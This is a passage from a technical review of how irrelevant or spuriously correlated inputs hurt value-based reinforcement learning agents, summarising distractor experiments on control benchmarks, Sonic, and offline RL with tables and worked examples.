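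In a shared network, moving targets can cause errors even without memorisation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes how fitting the training data and then updating the target network can change the targets of transitions the network hasn't trained on. The TD error on held-out data may then rise with each update. The paper attributes this rise to limited network capacity combined with changing targets, and argues that large batches make the problem worse in small networks because fitting some transitions worsens the fit to others. Irrelevant inputs would presumably use up some of that capacity, and Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the damage in their experiments.

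Che and colleagues tested how the time horizon of the targets affects the features. The horizon depends on the discount factor γ, because a change in an estimate k steps away affects the current target in proportion to γᵏ. At 32 steps, the effect is about 21 times smaller with γ = 0.9 than with γ = 0.99. They trained three networks with γ = 0.75, about 0.92 and about 0.97, and passed their features to a fourth network, which chose the actions and used γ = 0.99. The fourth network's loss could not change the other three.

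On 57 Atari games with four seeds each, the new agent's average final score was 1.06, compared with 0.93 for the original Q-learning agent, and it did better on 40 of the games. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The final score dropped by about 0.10 when the long-horizon losses also trained the earlier networks, and by about 0.06 when all four networks used a discount factor of 0.99. A single network with as many parameters scored 0.13 less than the full system, so extra size doesn't explain the gain.

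Freezing the three feature networks at their random initial weights also lowered performance by about 0.10, so training on value targets had improved them. Cetin and colleagues' encoder, by contrast, did worse after training than at random weights. The experiment used the standard games, so its results concern the stability of the targets rather than distractors. Shorter horizons would also limit how much a slow distractor's weight can be multiplied. For a signal that never changes, the multiplier 1/(1 − γρ) is 100 at γ = 0.99 but 4 at γ = 0.75. An experiment that adds a slow distractor would be needed to test whether features learned at short horizons contain less of it.

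## How much do irrelevant inputs hurt when the task itself is unchanged?

A direct way to measure the damage is to take a task an agent can already learn and add inputs that affect neither the true state nor the reward. The best possible return stays the same, so if the agent ends up with a lower return, the extra inputs have made learning harder.

### Extra signals for simulated robots

Liu and colleagues ran this test on six robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated benchmark where episode returns range from 0 to 1,000. Each task has 5 to 24 true inputs, such as joint positions and velocities. Liu and colleagues added 6, 50 or 100 distractors, trained SAC for 300,000 steps and averaged the final return over five random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same agent on the true inputs alone.

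| Task | True inputs | No distractors | 6 distractors | 50 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| hopper_hop | 15 | 6 | – | 0 | – |
| finger_spin | 9 | 775 | – | 365 | – |
| reacher_hard | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |
| cartpole_swingup | 5 | 821 | – | 725 | – |

Six distractors clearly lowered the return only on reacher_hard, where an arm has to reach a small target. With 50, the agent learned almost nothing on reacher_hard and lost three-quarters of its return on cheetah_run. On walker_walk, 50 distractors did no harm, but 100 cut the return almost in half. Some agents with distractors scored higher than the comparison agent, probably by chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was over 100 points in several settings. The hopper_hop result means little because the agent failed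 at that task even without distractors.

Liu and colleagues argue that the ratio of distractors to true inputs predicts the damage better than the number of distractors. In a second experiment, they used up to 150 distractors on walker_walk, cheetah_run and reacher_hard, with three seeds per setting. Where there were at least as many distractors as true inputs, the fraction of the return that the agent kept fell roughly in proportion to

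(distractors / true inputs)^−1.71

According to the fit, doubling the ratio would cut the return by about 70%. The fit uses 13 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 1.08 to 2.23.

Two tasks outside the fit don't follow this curve. The curve crosses one half at a ratio of about 1.7, so an agent on cartpole_swingup, where the ratio was 10, should have kept about 2% of its return, but it kept 88%. On finger_spin, the agent kept 47%, compared with a predicted value of about 7%. The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the ratio. One possible reason is that cartpole_swingup rewards partial progress, while reacher_hard gives no reward until the arm reaches the target. Early in training on reacher_hard, a critic has little to learn from except its own estimates, and Cetin and colleagues found that critics can fit their own noise in that situation.

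The mix of distractors also changed along with their number:

| Kind of distractor | Set of 6 | Set of 50 | Set of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent processes and oscillators | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Signals that mimic true inputs | 0 | 28 | 60 |
| Reward-correlated signals | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The collapse on reacher_hard between 6 and 50 distractors could therefore come from the larger number of distractors or from the new kinds. Liu and colleagues don't report returns for each kind separately, and reward-correlated signals made up only 12% and 14% of the larger sets. The experiment shows that a mixture of irrelevant signals can ruin learning, but not that their correlation with reward was responsible.

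With 100 distractors, TD3 scored 142 on walker_walk and 67 on cheetah_run, compared with 781 and 425 on the true inputs alone. It kept 18% of its return on walker_walk, where SAC kept 53%. Liu and colleagues suggest that TD3 is more sensitive because it lacks SAC's reward for random choices. But on cheetah_run TD3 kept 16% and SAC 13%, so the explanation fits only walker_walk. Both algorithms train their critics on bootstrapped targets, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the damage comes from bootstrapping.

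### Finding the inputs that the agent controls

Liu and colleagues also developed a way to remove the distractors before training. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, tests which inputs respond to the agent's actions:

1. The agent runs 80 episodes of 200 steps with a simple probing policy, whose actions rise and fall in waves and respond weakly to the state. It then runs 80 more episodes in which it draws every action uniformly at random.
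2. For each input and episode, the algorithm computes the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
3. It compares the two sets of episodes with a t-test for each of the three intervals. It multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, because three tests give three chances of a false alarm.
4. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit false discoveries to 5% of the selected inputs on average.
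5. It sets all other inputs to zero for the rest of training.

An input that the agent can't influence behaves the same way in both sets of episodes, apart from random variation. The test takes 32,000 steps, about a tenth of the training budget, and needs no neural network.

SAC with the selected inputs matched the agent given only the true inputs in 11 of 12 settings. With 50 distractors, it scored 929 on reacher_hard and 479 on cheetah_run. On walker_walk, the test missed 8% to 15% of the true inputs on average, but this did not lower the return, apparently because some of those inputs were redundant.

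A simpler approach would be to keep the inputs most closely associated with the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which this fails because of a hidden variable C:

action = C + noise

next state = β × action + noise

distractor = C + noise

Suppose C has a variance of 1, β is 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.1 in the action and the distractor but 1 in the next state. The correlation with the action is then 0.91 for the distractor and 0.72 for the next state. Mutual information with the action, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is 0.88 for the distractor and 0.37 for the next state. A selector that ranks inputs by mutual information would therefore choose the distractor, although the action has no effect on it. If the agent draws its actions at random with the same variance, the distractor's correlation drops to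 zero and the next state's remains 0.72.

To test this on robots, Liu and colleagues created a hidden process with a persistence of 0.95 and a block of 12 extra distractors. The hidden process could disturb the probing policy's actions, drive the distractors, do both, or do neither. It is a confounder only when it does both. They compared their test with five other selectors on three tasks, and the table below includes the two that did best when the hidden process did neither. One ranked inputs by mutual information. The other trained a network to predict an action from the observations before and after it, and ranked inputs by how much the network's error grew without them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of selected inputs that are true with the share of true inputs that are selected, and a perfect selection scores 1.

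| What the hidden process affects | Randomised actions | Mutual information | Working out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Actions only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Distractors only | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With confounding, the mutual-information selector admitted nearly all 12 extra distractors on walker_walk. Its score had already fallen to 0.72 when the hidden process disturbed only the actions, so more than a third of the total drop occurred without confounding. The experiment shows that confounding can mislead a selector, but Liu and colleagues trained no agents on these selections, so it doesn't measure how much confounded distractors lower an agent's return.

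### Why the other selectors did so badly

In the main experiment, selecting inputs by mutual information was often worse than keeping them all. On walker_walk with 50 distractors, it gave a return of 129, compared with 902 for the agent that saw every input. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to distractors that look relevant. But they set the competing selectors to keep exactly as many inputs as there were true ones, so every distractor a selector kept took the place of a true input.

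On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, the selector that worked out actions kept four of the six true inputs and two distractors, and the agent scored 28. The two missing inputs are a much better explanation for this score than the two distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame. An agent with all six true inputs and six distractors scored 748 on the same task. When Liu and colleagues' own test selected inputs with 100 distractors present, it kept all six true inputs and about one distractor on average, and the agent scored 907.

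The benchmark also doesn't expose a weakness of selecting inputs by control. Liu and colleagues count every true input as controllable and every distractor as uncontrollable, so keeping the controllable inputs is always correct. In other tasks, the test could remove an essential input that the agent can't control, such as the coordinates of a target that a robot arm has to reach. It would also keep an irrelevant input that responds to the agent, like the bird that flies off when someone opens the curtain, even when the agent's influence is weak. In a separate experiment, the test detected inputs that were only about 5% action-driven.

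The test can also miss controllable inputs, because it measures how much an input changes from step to step. Liu and colleagues added six inputs whose average level depended on the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. The test found none of them on reacher_hard and at most 7% on two other tasks. When they added a second test for differences in the average level, the two tests together found all of them.

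### Noise that is new at every step

According to the persistence formula, backups multiply the spurious weight of slow signals but not of signals that are new at every step. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this milder kind of distractor in large numbers. They added independent, normally distributed noise to the inputs of four simulated robots until noise made up as much as 99% of the observation. They trained SAC and TD3 for a million steps with five seeds. When 90% of the inputs were noise, TD3 reached the following returns:

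| Robot | True inputs | Noise inputs | TD3 | TD3 with a noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 3,384 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 153 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 153 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 11 | 99 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

The filter gives a rough idea of how well TD3 could perform if the noise did not disturb it. The filter starts with a fifth of the usual connections between the inputs and the network's first layer. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest connections and adds new ones at random. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow strong and survive.

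Ordinary TD3 reached 77% to 88% of the filtered agent's return on the three smaller robots, with nine noise inputs for every true one. Liu and colleagues' fitted curve predicts a loss of about 97% at the same ratio. Slow signals being more harmful than fast ones would explain this difference, but the evidence is weak because Grooten and colleagues used different tasks and trained for more than three times as long.

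The Humanoid had the same ratio of noise to true inputs as the others, but on it TD3 scored only a sixth as much as the filtered agent. The absolute number of distractors probably matters, as it does for useless features in a linear regression. The Humanoid is also harder to control, with 17 action dimensions instead of 3 to 6. A fault in this version of the simulator also left the Humanoid's contact-force readings at zero, which means many of the 376 inputs counted as true contained no information.

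Some of the damage in this kind of experiment has nothing to do with correlation. In a test on HalfCheetah with 98% noise, Grooten and colleagues shifted the average of the noise away from zero:

| Average of the noise | SAC | SAC with a noise filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,124 | 9,250 |
| 1 | 3,744 | 5,642 |
| −2 | 419 | 5,048 |
| 4 | −35 | 637 |

A constant shift can't correlate with reward, but the shifts of the 833 noise inputs add up in the network's first layer, where they can overwhelm the 17 true inputs. Subtracting each input's average before training would presumably remove this effect. SAC also got worse when Grooten and colleagues kept the noise's average at zero but raised its standard deviation from 1 to 16. Poorly scaled inputs are thus a plausible cause of part of the drop in performance, since neither change makes a distractor more relevant to the task.

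The cause of the drop in the shifted-noise test could also explain another of their results. When they drew the noise from the same range of values as the true inputs, TD3's return on HalfCheetah fell well below its return with standard noise. They expected this noise to be harder to distinguish from the true inputs, but it also takes on their averages and scales, which differ from those of standard noise.

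Just reducing the amount of noise that enters the network also helped. On Humanoid, a network with a fixed, random fifth of the input connections did better than ordinary TD3 but worse than the adaptive filter.

### When the agent has to predict the distractors

Some agents learn a model that predicts the next observation, then train the value function partly on transitions that the model generates. If the model's prediction is off by ε, the target becomes

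r + γV(s′ + ε)

An error in predicting a distractor changes the Bellman target only if V depends on that distractor. But a model trained in the ordinary way has to predict every input accurately, so it may use much of its capacity on distractors and predict the robot's own movements less well.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They appended 5 to 20 distractors, whose values z changed at every step according to

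z ← z + sin(Az)

where A is a fixed matrix of random numbers. When the values reached a limit of 20, they jumped back to their starting point. Each distractor moves by at most 1 per step between jumps, so it changes slowly compared with its range. The sine function and the jumps make it hard for a neural network to predict.

An agent using SAC with a learned model reached a return of about 3,200 without distractors and did about as well with five. With more, its return fell steadily, and with 20 it could no longer keep the robot upright consistently. Limited network capacity may explain the decline, since the same networks had to learn the dynamics of both the robot and the distractors. In a separate test without distractors, making the model smaller also ruined performance.

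Voelcker and colleagues then weighted each input's error in the model's training loss by the squared derivative of V with respect to that input. If V barely depends on a distractor, predicting it badly adds almost nothing to the loss. The agent trained with this loss did much better with 15 distractors but also failed with 20.

The improvement is indirect evidence that a critic trained by backups can learn to ignore slow distractors. The new loss can help only if V is less sensitive to the distractors than to the true inputs, and Voelcker and colleagues say V's sensitivity to the distractors became small during training. They suspect that with 20 distractors, the critic could no longer distinguish them from the true inputs using the available data. TD3, which has no model, still scored 2,942 on Hopper with 99 noise inputs. The experiments differ in training time and in their distractors,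 but the comparison suggests that predicting distractors can hurt performance more than merely receiving them as inputs.

### Changing backgrounds, colours and camera angles

In the image version of the DeepMind Control Suite, the camera sees the robot against a fixed background. The background pixels are irrelevant, but they are also harmless, because something that never changes can't correlate with reward. Zhang, Wu and Pineau proposed more natural benchmarks, including video backgrounds, in 2018. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, later combined three kinds of visual change:

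- **Background:** a scene from a set of real videos replaces the plain background.
- **Colour:** the colours of all objects vary at random.
- **Camera:** the camera's angle, distance and tilt vary at random.

In the static version, each episode has one background frame, one set of colours and one camera position. In the moving version, the video plays and the colours and camera change smoothly. The easy setting uses four videos and small changes in colour and camera position, and the medium setting uses eight videos and changes twice as large. The robot's physics and rewards stay the same.

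Stone and colleagues trained SAC and QT-Opt on six tasks for 500,000 steps, with five seeds per task. QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. It has no actor and instead searches for the action with the highest estimated value. Each algorithm also had a version that randomly cropped the images during training, a common technique called RAD. The agents faced the same kinds of change in training and in the final evaluation, and had these average returns:

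| Agent | No changes | Easy, static | Easy, moving | Medium, static | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

The agents with cropping are the more useful baseline because those without it learned poorly even from clean images. SAC with cropping lost 68% of its return in the easy moving setting and 89% in the medium one. In the medium moving setting, the agents did only slightly better than agents that saw nothing useful because their camera faced away from the robot.

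These losses overstate the effect of irrelevant inputs, because two of the three changes also affect how the robot looks. When the camera moves, the same robot position produces different pixels, and the agent has to learn to recognise it from every angle. Only the background is clearly a distractor feature. Stone and colleagues also tested each change separately. For SAC with cropping, the fractions of the original return were:

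| Setting | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Easy, moving | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Medium, static | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Medium, moving | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

A moving video background reduced the agent's return by about a fifth to a quarter, much less than the combined changes did. In the medium moving setting, the camera caused most of the loss. The combined loss was larger than the separate losses imply. If each change had independently reduced the return by the fraction shown, the agent would have kept 0.45 × 0.71 × 0.81, or 26%, of its return, but it kept 11%.

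Static backgrounds did more harm than moving ones. Stone and colleagues suggest this is because a moving background exposes the agent to more variety. A related reason is that a background that stays the same for a whole episode has a persistence of 1, the value at which chance correlations do the most harm according to the persistence formula. TD and Monte Carlo learning are equally vulnerable at that value, so this result isn't evidence against bootstrapping in particular.

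With clean images and cropping, SAC and QT-Opt performed about equally. In the easy settings, QT-Opt did better, clearly so with static changes, even though its targets use the action with the highest estimated value. These results don't support a simple case against the control backup either. They also don't show that taking the maximum helps, because the algorithms differ in other ways, including the loss function.

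### What the critic teaches the image encoder

An agent that learns from images has to find the relevant parts before it can estimate their value. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) studied which training signals help it find them when natural videos play in the background. They used six DeepMind Control Suite tasks and started from SAC, whose encoder turns each image into a short list of features. They then added predictions of the next reward and the next features. The encoder learned from these predictions and from the critic, but not from the actor.

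Removing the reward prediction caused performance to collapse. Tomar and colleagues explain that the encoder can make the next features perfectly predictable by giving every image the same features. The reward prediction prevents this, because images that lead to different rewards then need different features. The critic also needs to distinguish images, and without distractors its training signal is enough to keep the features from becoming identical. They argue that with distractors this signal is too noisy, because it depends on value estimates that are still poor early in training.

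This is close to a direct claim that bootstrapped targets provide a poor training signal when there are distractors. A second result also fits that claim. When Tomar and colleagues trained the prediction of the next features to match the critic's values, the agent did worse than their simpler version, whether or not they kept the reward prediction.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of bootstrapping. The collapse occurred while the agent was still training on next-feature prediction, which pushes the encoder towards constant features. A Monte Carlo critic might also give too noisy a signal to counteract this, since its returns include randomness from many steps. Testing such a critic in the same agent would distinguish between the two explanations.

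Reward prediction is also an imperfect guide to which inputs are relevant. When Tomar and colleagues replaced the small network that predicted rewards with a linear function, performance dropped. They suggest that a linear function forces the features to contain little beyond what the next reward depends on. For example, a walking robot's reward may depend only on the movement of its centre of mass, but the agent needs to know the angle and speed of every joint to keep walking.

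They also found that cropping helps partly because the robot is usually in the centre of benchmark images, so cropping removes background and keeps the robot. Flipping or rotating the images, which leaves the background in, didn't improve on their own agent. The agents with cropping in the Distracting Control Suite may therefore have had some protection from distractors, and an agent without that protection could lose more if the robot were often near the edge of the image.

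Image distractors were still a problem for newer agents in 2026. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that distractors significantly degrade Dreamer, an agent that learns a model by reconstructing images. Their own agent, designed to resist distractors, did significantly better than earlier methods on the Distracting Control Suite. But on robot manipulation tasks set in front of real indoor scenes, it did not perform significantly differently from DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer that still reconstructs the whole image and had more than three times as many parameters. DreamerV3 may have been large enough to model the background and still learn the task, as the experiments with small models on Hopper would suggest.

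## What happens when a cue that went with reward in training stops doing so?

In the tests with added inputs, the distractors behaved the same way in training and evaluation, so they could only hurt performance by making learning harder. Even an agent that has learned its task well can perform worse if it relies partly on a cue that accompanied reward throughout training and that cue later stops accompanying reward.

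A timer, a score display or a background that scrolls as the agent advances predicts the return under the training policy and environment, so more of the same data only confirms the correlation. Value estimates that depend on such a cue can be exactly right and have zero Bellman error in every state the agent has visited.

A change in the agent's own behaviour can break the correlation. Suppose a robot always walks towards its charger at the same speed, so that a clock predicts its position perfectly. If the robot later begins stopping for obstacles, it will be further from the charger than the clock indicates, and a value function that relies on the clock will overestimate the return. The robot can correct this error from new data if it is still learning, but the error will remain if the change comes after training has ended.

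### A corridor with coloured walls

For example, an agent might train in a corridor of four cells, with a goal at the end that gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. During training, the walls are blue in the cell four steps from the goal, green at three steps, yellow at two and red at one. The agent observes its cell and the wall colour as on-off inputs, and it learns a linear value function whose weights all start at zero.

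Each update changes the weight for the current cell and the weight for its colour by the same amount, so each ends up with half of the correct value. TD and Monte Carlo learning produce the same split, because both multiply their error by the inputs that are switched on. Now suppose that in testing every colour moves one cell along, and red moves to the start:

| Steps to goal | Colour in testing | Correct value | From cell | From colour | Agent's estimate |
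|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Red | 0.729 | 0.365 | 0.500 | 0.865 |
| 3 | Blue | 0.810 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.770 |
| 2 | Green | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.855 |
| 1 | Yellow | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.950 |

Suppose the agent knows where each move leads, can wait in place, and chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Three steps from the goal, the estimate is 0.855 for the position ahead and 0.865 for the one behind, so the agent turns back. It then stays beside the red wall.

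Bootstrapping can hide this mistake, though it didn't cause it. If the agent walks forward from three steps away, its TD target is 0.9 × 0.855, which equals its current estimate of 0.770. The target also equals the estimate at two steps. Both estimates are too low, but the TD error is zero because the colours still follow each other in the training order. Monte Carlo returns of 0.81 and 0.9 would reveal both errors after a single walk, whereas TD has to correct the cell nearest the goal first and then work backward.

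An agent that had learned Q-values for each action would still walk to the goal, even though those values would be wrong. In training, going forward was the best action whatever the colour, so it would still have the highest Q-value for any combination of cell and colour.

A cue can mislead such an agent only if different values of the cue went with different actions in training. Suppose the goal can be at either end of a corridor, a sign shows which end, and in training a lamp always lights up at the same end as the goal. If the lamp's input is twice as large as the sign's, gradient learning from zero weights gives it twice the weight, so the lamp has four-fifths of the total effect. When the sign and the lamp later disagree, the agent follows the lamp to the wrong end.

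This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) credit Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues with showing that it can occur even when the reward signal was correct throughout training. The corridor example suggests why a correct reward isn't enough, since following the lamp earned the same reward as following the sign.

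### Adding a misleading view to any task

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way to add such cues to any task. They leave the states, rewards and transitions alone and give the agent an observation in two parts:

o = [f(s), g_θ(s)]

The function f is the same in every level of the task, while g_θ changes with the level θ. In the linear version, f(s) and g_θ(s) are each the state multiplied by a matrix that loses no information, so within a single level the agent could act perfectly using either one. g_θ(s) is still a distractor feature, because f(s) already determines the state. Song and colleagues train the agent on a limited number of levels and then test it on new ones.

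A very simple case has an exact solution. The state s consists of n normally distributed numbers, the action a is a linear function of the observation, and the next state is s + a. The cost is ½‖s + a‖², so the best action is −s. This is a one-step version of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Let p be the number of level-specific inputs and m the number of training levels, and assume that the matrices of different levels are perpendicular to each other. Gradient descent from zero weights then takes a share m/(m + 1) of the action from the reliable inputs and 1/(m + 1) from the level-specific ones. With one training level, the split is half and half, as in the corridor. The expected cost in a new level simplifies to

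n(1 + mn/p) / [2(m + 1)²]

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, the loss is about 1.26 after training on one level and 0.045 after training on ten, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

Random initial weights make the result much worse. Training on ten levels with 10 state variables each determines the policy along only 100 of the 1,010 possible input directions. The gradient is zero along the others, so the weights there keep their random initial values. These weights have no effect in the training levels but change the agent's actions in a new one. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, they add 50 to the expected cost, which makes the trained agent far worse than one that does nothing. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they add only 0.5.

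Song and colleagues differentiated the cost directly, so their problem has no value function. But linear TD and Monte Carlo regression also change their weights only along inputs that occur in the data, so both would keep the same kind of leftover weights. The theorem therefore points to a weakness of gradient learning from limited data, with or without backups.

Song and colleagues found that in the full regulator, where the task continues over many steps, the gap between training and test costs grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. The one-step formula doesn't predict this growth. They suggest that because the full problem's cost is non-convex, gradient descent finds worse solutions when there are more irrelevant inputs.

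### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues found a natural example in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent earned reward for moving to the right. It trained on 47 levels until its reward reached 5,000, then played 11 new levels. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures, which move backward as the character runs forward.

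A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network responds to, but not how much its performance depends on them. Song and colleagues therefore trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached a reward of 5,000. The game is deterministic, so an agent can learn which button to press at which time without seeing where it is.

They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between runs was about 40. The scoreboard therefore harmed generalisation, but covering it closed only 2% to 3% of the gap between the test reward and the training reward of 5,000. The background may explain some of the rest. New levels also have new layouts, and an agent can fail on those even if no irrelevant input misleads it.

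### Larger networks and different architectures

In the regulator, Song and colleagues found that adding linear layers or widening them reduced the gap between training and test costs, even though a larger network might be expected to memorise more of the irrelevant detail. A stack of linear layers can represent only the policies that a single layer can, so the improvement must come from how gradient descent trains the larger network. This effect is called implicit regularisation because it favours simpler solutions without an explicit penalty.

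The benefit was less consistent in simulated control tasks with nonlinear networks. With ten training levels, 30 reliable inputs and 100 level-specific ones, wider networks generalised better on Swimmer and deeper ones on CartPole. The result also depended on the activation function. On HalfCheetah, too many tanh layers hurt training itself.

For a test of pure memorisation, Song and colleagues showed image networks only the level-specific part of the observation. A policy can't work on new levels in this test, so success on the training levels means that the network has memorised them. With the regulator as the underlying task, three networks gave these results:

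| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 |

NatureCNN and IMPALA differ by less than 4% in their number of parameters, so size can't explain why one memorised so many more levels. Song and colleagues point to IMPALA's residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Their results on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, also suggest that architecture matters more than size. After training on 100 levels, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers all reached the maximum score of 10 on those levels, but scored 5.5, 5 and 5.5 on new ones.

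These experiments provide little evidence about Bellman backups. Song and colleagues used exact gradient descent for the regulator and PPO for the simulated control tasks and CoinRun. PPO has a critic, but its actor learns by policy gradient. Song and colleagues don't name the algorithm that trained the Sonic agents, and they leave open whether larger networks would help Q-learning in the same way.

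### Correlations between parts of the state

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests SAC, so it gives more direct evidence about a critic trained by backups. It uses four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks in which a hidden cause makes two parts of the state correlate during training. In testing, this relationship is changed or reversed. The table gives returns after the shift, scaled so that SAC's return without a shift is 1. RSC-SAC is the paper's own variant of SAC.

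| Task | What went together in training | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Daylight and heavy traffic | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks and low speed, motorcycles and high speed | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | A cube's colour and its side of the table | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | The shape of a dirty patch and a cube's position | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Stack | A cube and a plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.77 |
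| Door | A door's distance and the height of its handle | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians crossing and a green light | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | Another car's position and aggressive driving | 0.13 | 1.02 |

The first four tasks pair a relevant feature with an irrelevant one, and SAC kept just under half its return on average when those pairings changed. In Lift, for example, the agent had seen both colours and both sides of the table during training. Only the combinations were new, and the colour didn't affect how the arm should lift the cube.

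The other four tasks pair two relevant parts of the state, so they test something broader than distractors. On average, SAC's return fell to about a third of its original value. In Behavior, the shift also makes the other car brake to block the agent instead of accelerating, so the agent's losses there needn't come from a misleading cue.

RSC-SAC provides the best clue about the role of backups. It uses SAC's learning rule but alters some of the training transitions, replacing one state variable with a value from another sample and predicting the next state and reward with a learned model. This breaks up correlations such as the one between colour and position. In five of the eight tasks, RSC-SAC did almost as well after the shift as SAC had before it, and in some cases slightly better. So the same kind of backup can produce a robust agent when the data no longer contain the false correlation.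 Ding and colleagues didn't test a critic trained on Monte Carlo returns, so their experiments can't show whether such a critic would have lost less performance than ordinary SAC.

Training SAC with small random changes to the state was a poor substitute for breaking the correlation. Two versions trained this way scored 0.31 and 0.51 on Lift after the shift, below ordinary SAC. Small changes to a cube's position and colour preserve the correlation, because most green cubes are still on the left and most red ones on the right.

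### Why acting doesn't always reveal the false cue

Liu and colleagues' selection test uses random actions to break the link between the agent's actions and a confounded distractor. Ding and colleagues argue that random actions don't solve the problem they study, because their hidden variable links two parts of the state. For example, steering a car at random changes neither the brightness of the day nor the amount of traffic, so the two stay linked. To separate them, someone would have to set one independently, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a road.

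They say only that interaction can't fully remove the correlation, and in some tasks it might remove part of it. A robot arm that pushes a green cube to the right side of the table has created one of the missing combinations. But an agent has no reason to do this if it already earns the maximum reward by lifting the cube from where it is.

Ding and colleagues also constructed a small problem where even the exact optimal policy for the training environment fails. The state has two binary variables, both initially 0, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at each step where they are equal. The agent's first action sets the second variable, and nothing changes after that. A hidden switch sets the first variable, which is always 0 in training. The optimal policy in training is therefore to choose 0, which earns 100 over 100 steps.

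If the switch changes, the first variable becomes 1, and the same action earns only 1 point in total. An agent that chose its first action by tossing a coin would average 50.5 points whether or not the switch changed. Guarding against the change therefore means giving up about half the training return. An agent using exact backups would still choose 0, because that is the correct choice in the environment used to compute them. An agent can't tell that this choice is risky unless it knows something about which changes are possible.

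### False correlations in a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new experience, so even an accidental correlation may never go away. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) studies one such correlation, between how uncertain an action's value estimate is and whether the agent chooses that action. An action that appears rarely in the data has an uncertain value estimate, and a greedy agent tends to choose it when the estimate happens to be too high.

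Suppose action A gives an average reward of 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while action B gives an average reward of 0.8 and appears 4 times. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for B has a standard error of 0.5, and it is higher than the estimate for A in about 34% of such datasets. An online agent that chose B would soon correct the estimate with new rewards, but an offline agent can't collect more data.

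Deng and colleagues measure the error of a backup computed from the dataset as

ι(s, a) = (exact backup of Q)(s, a) − (backup estimated from the data)(s, a)

The term ι(s, a) is negative where the data make an action look too good. The agent's loss relative to the optimal policy includes the sum of −γᵗι(s, a) along the path the agent chooses. Because the agent chooses actions with high estimated values, its path tends to include actions whose values are overestimated. Errors at later steps also carry into the value estimates for earlier steps. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns from a sample of human lives in which a few people behaved badly and ended up doing well. Even if the rewards are exact, the robot may conclude that bad behaviour leads to good outcomes.

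Their remedy is to subtract a measure of uncertainty from each target. In the two-action example, subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces the chance of choosing B from 34% to about 1%.

Irrelevant inputs should make the problem worse. If an agent treated every combination of ten irrelevant on-off inputs as a separate state, the 10,000 samples of action A would leave about ten for each combination, and the standard error would rise from 0.01 to about 0.32. Deng and colleagues didn't test this, since they used 15 standard datasets for simulated robots and added no distractors.

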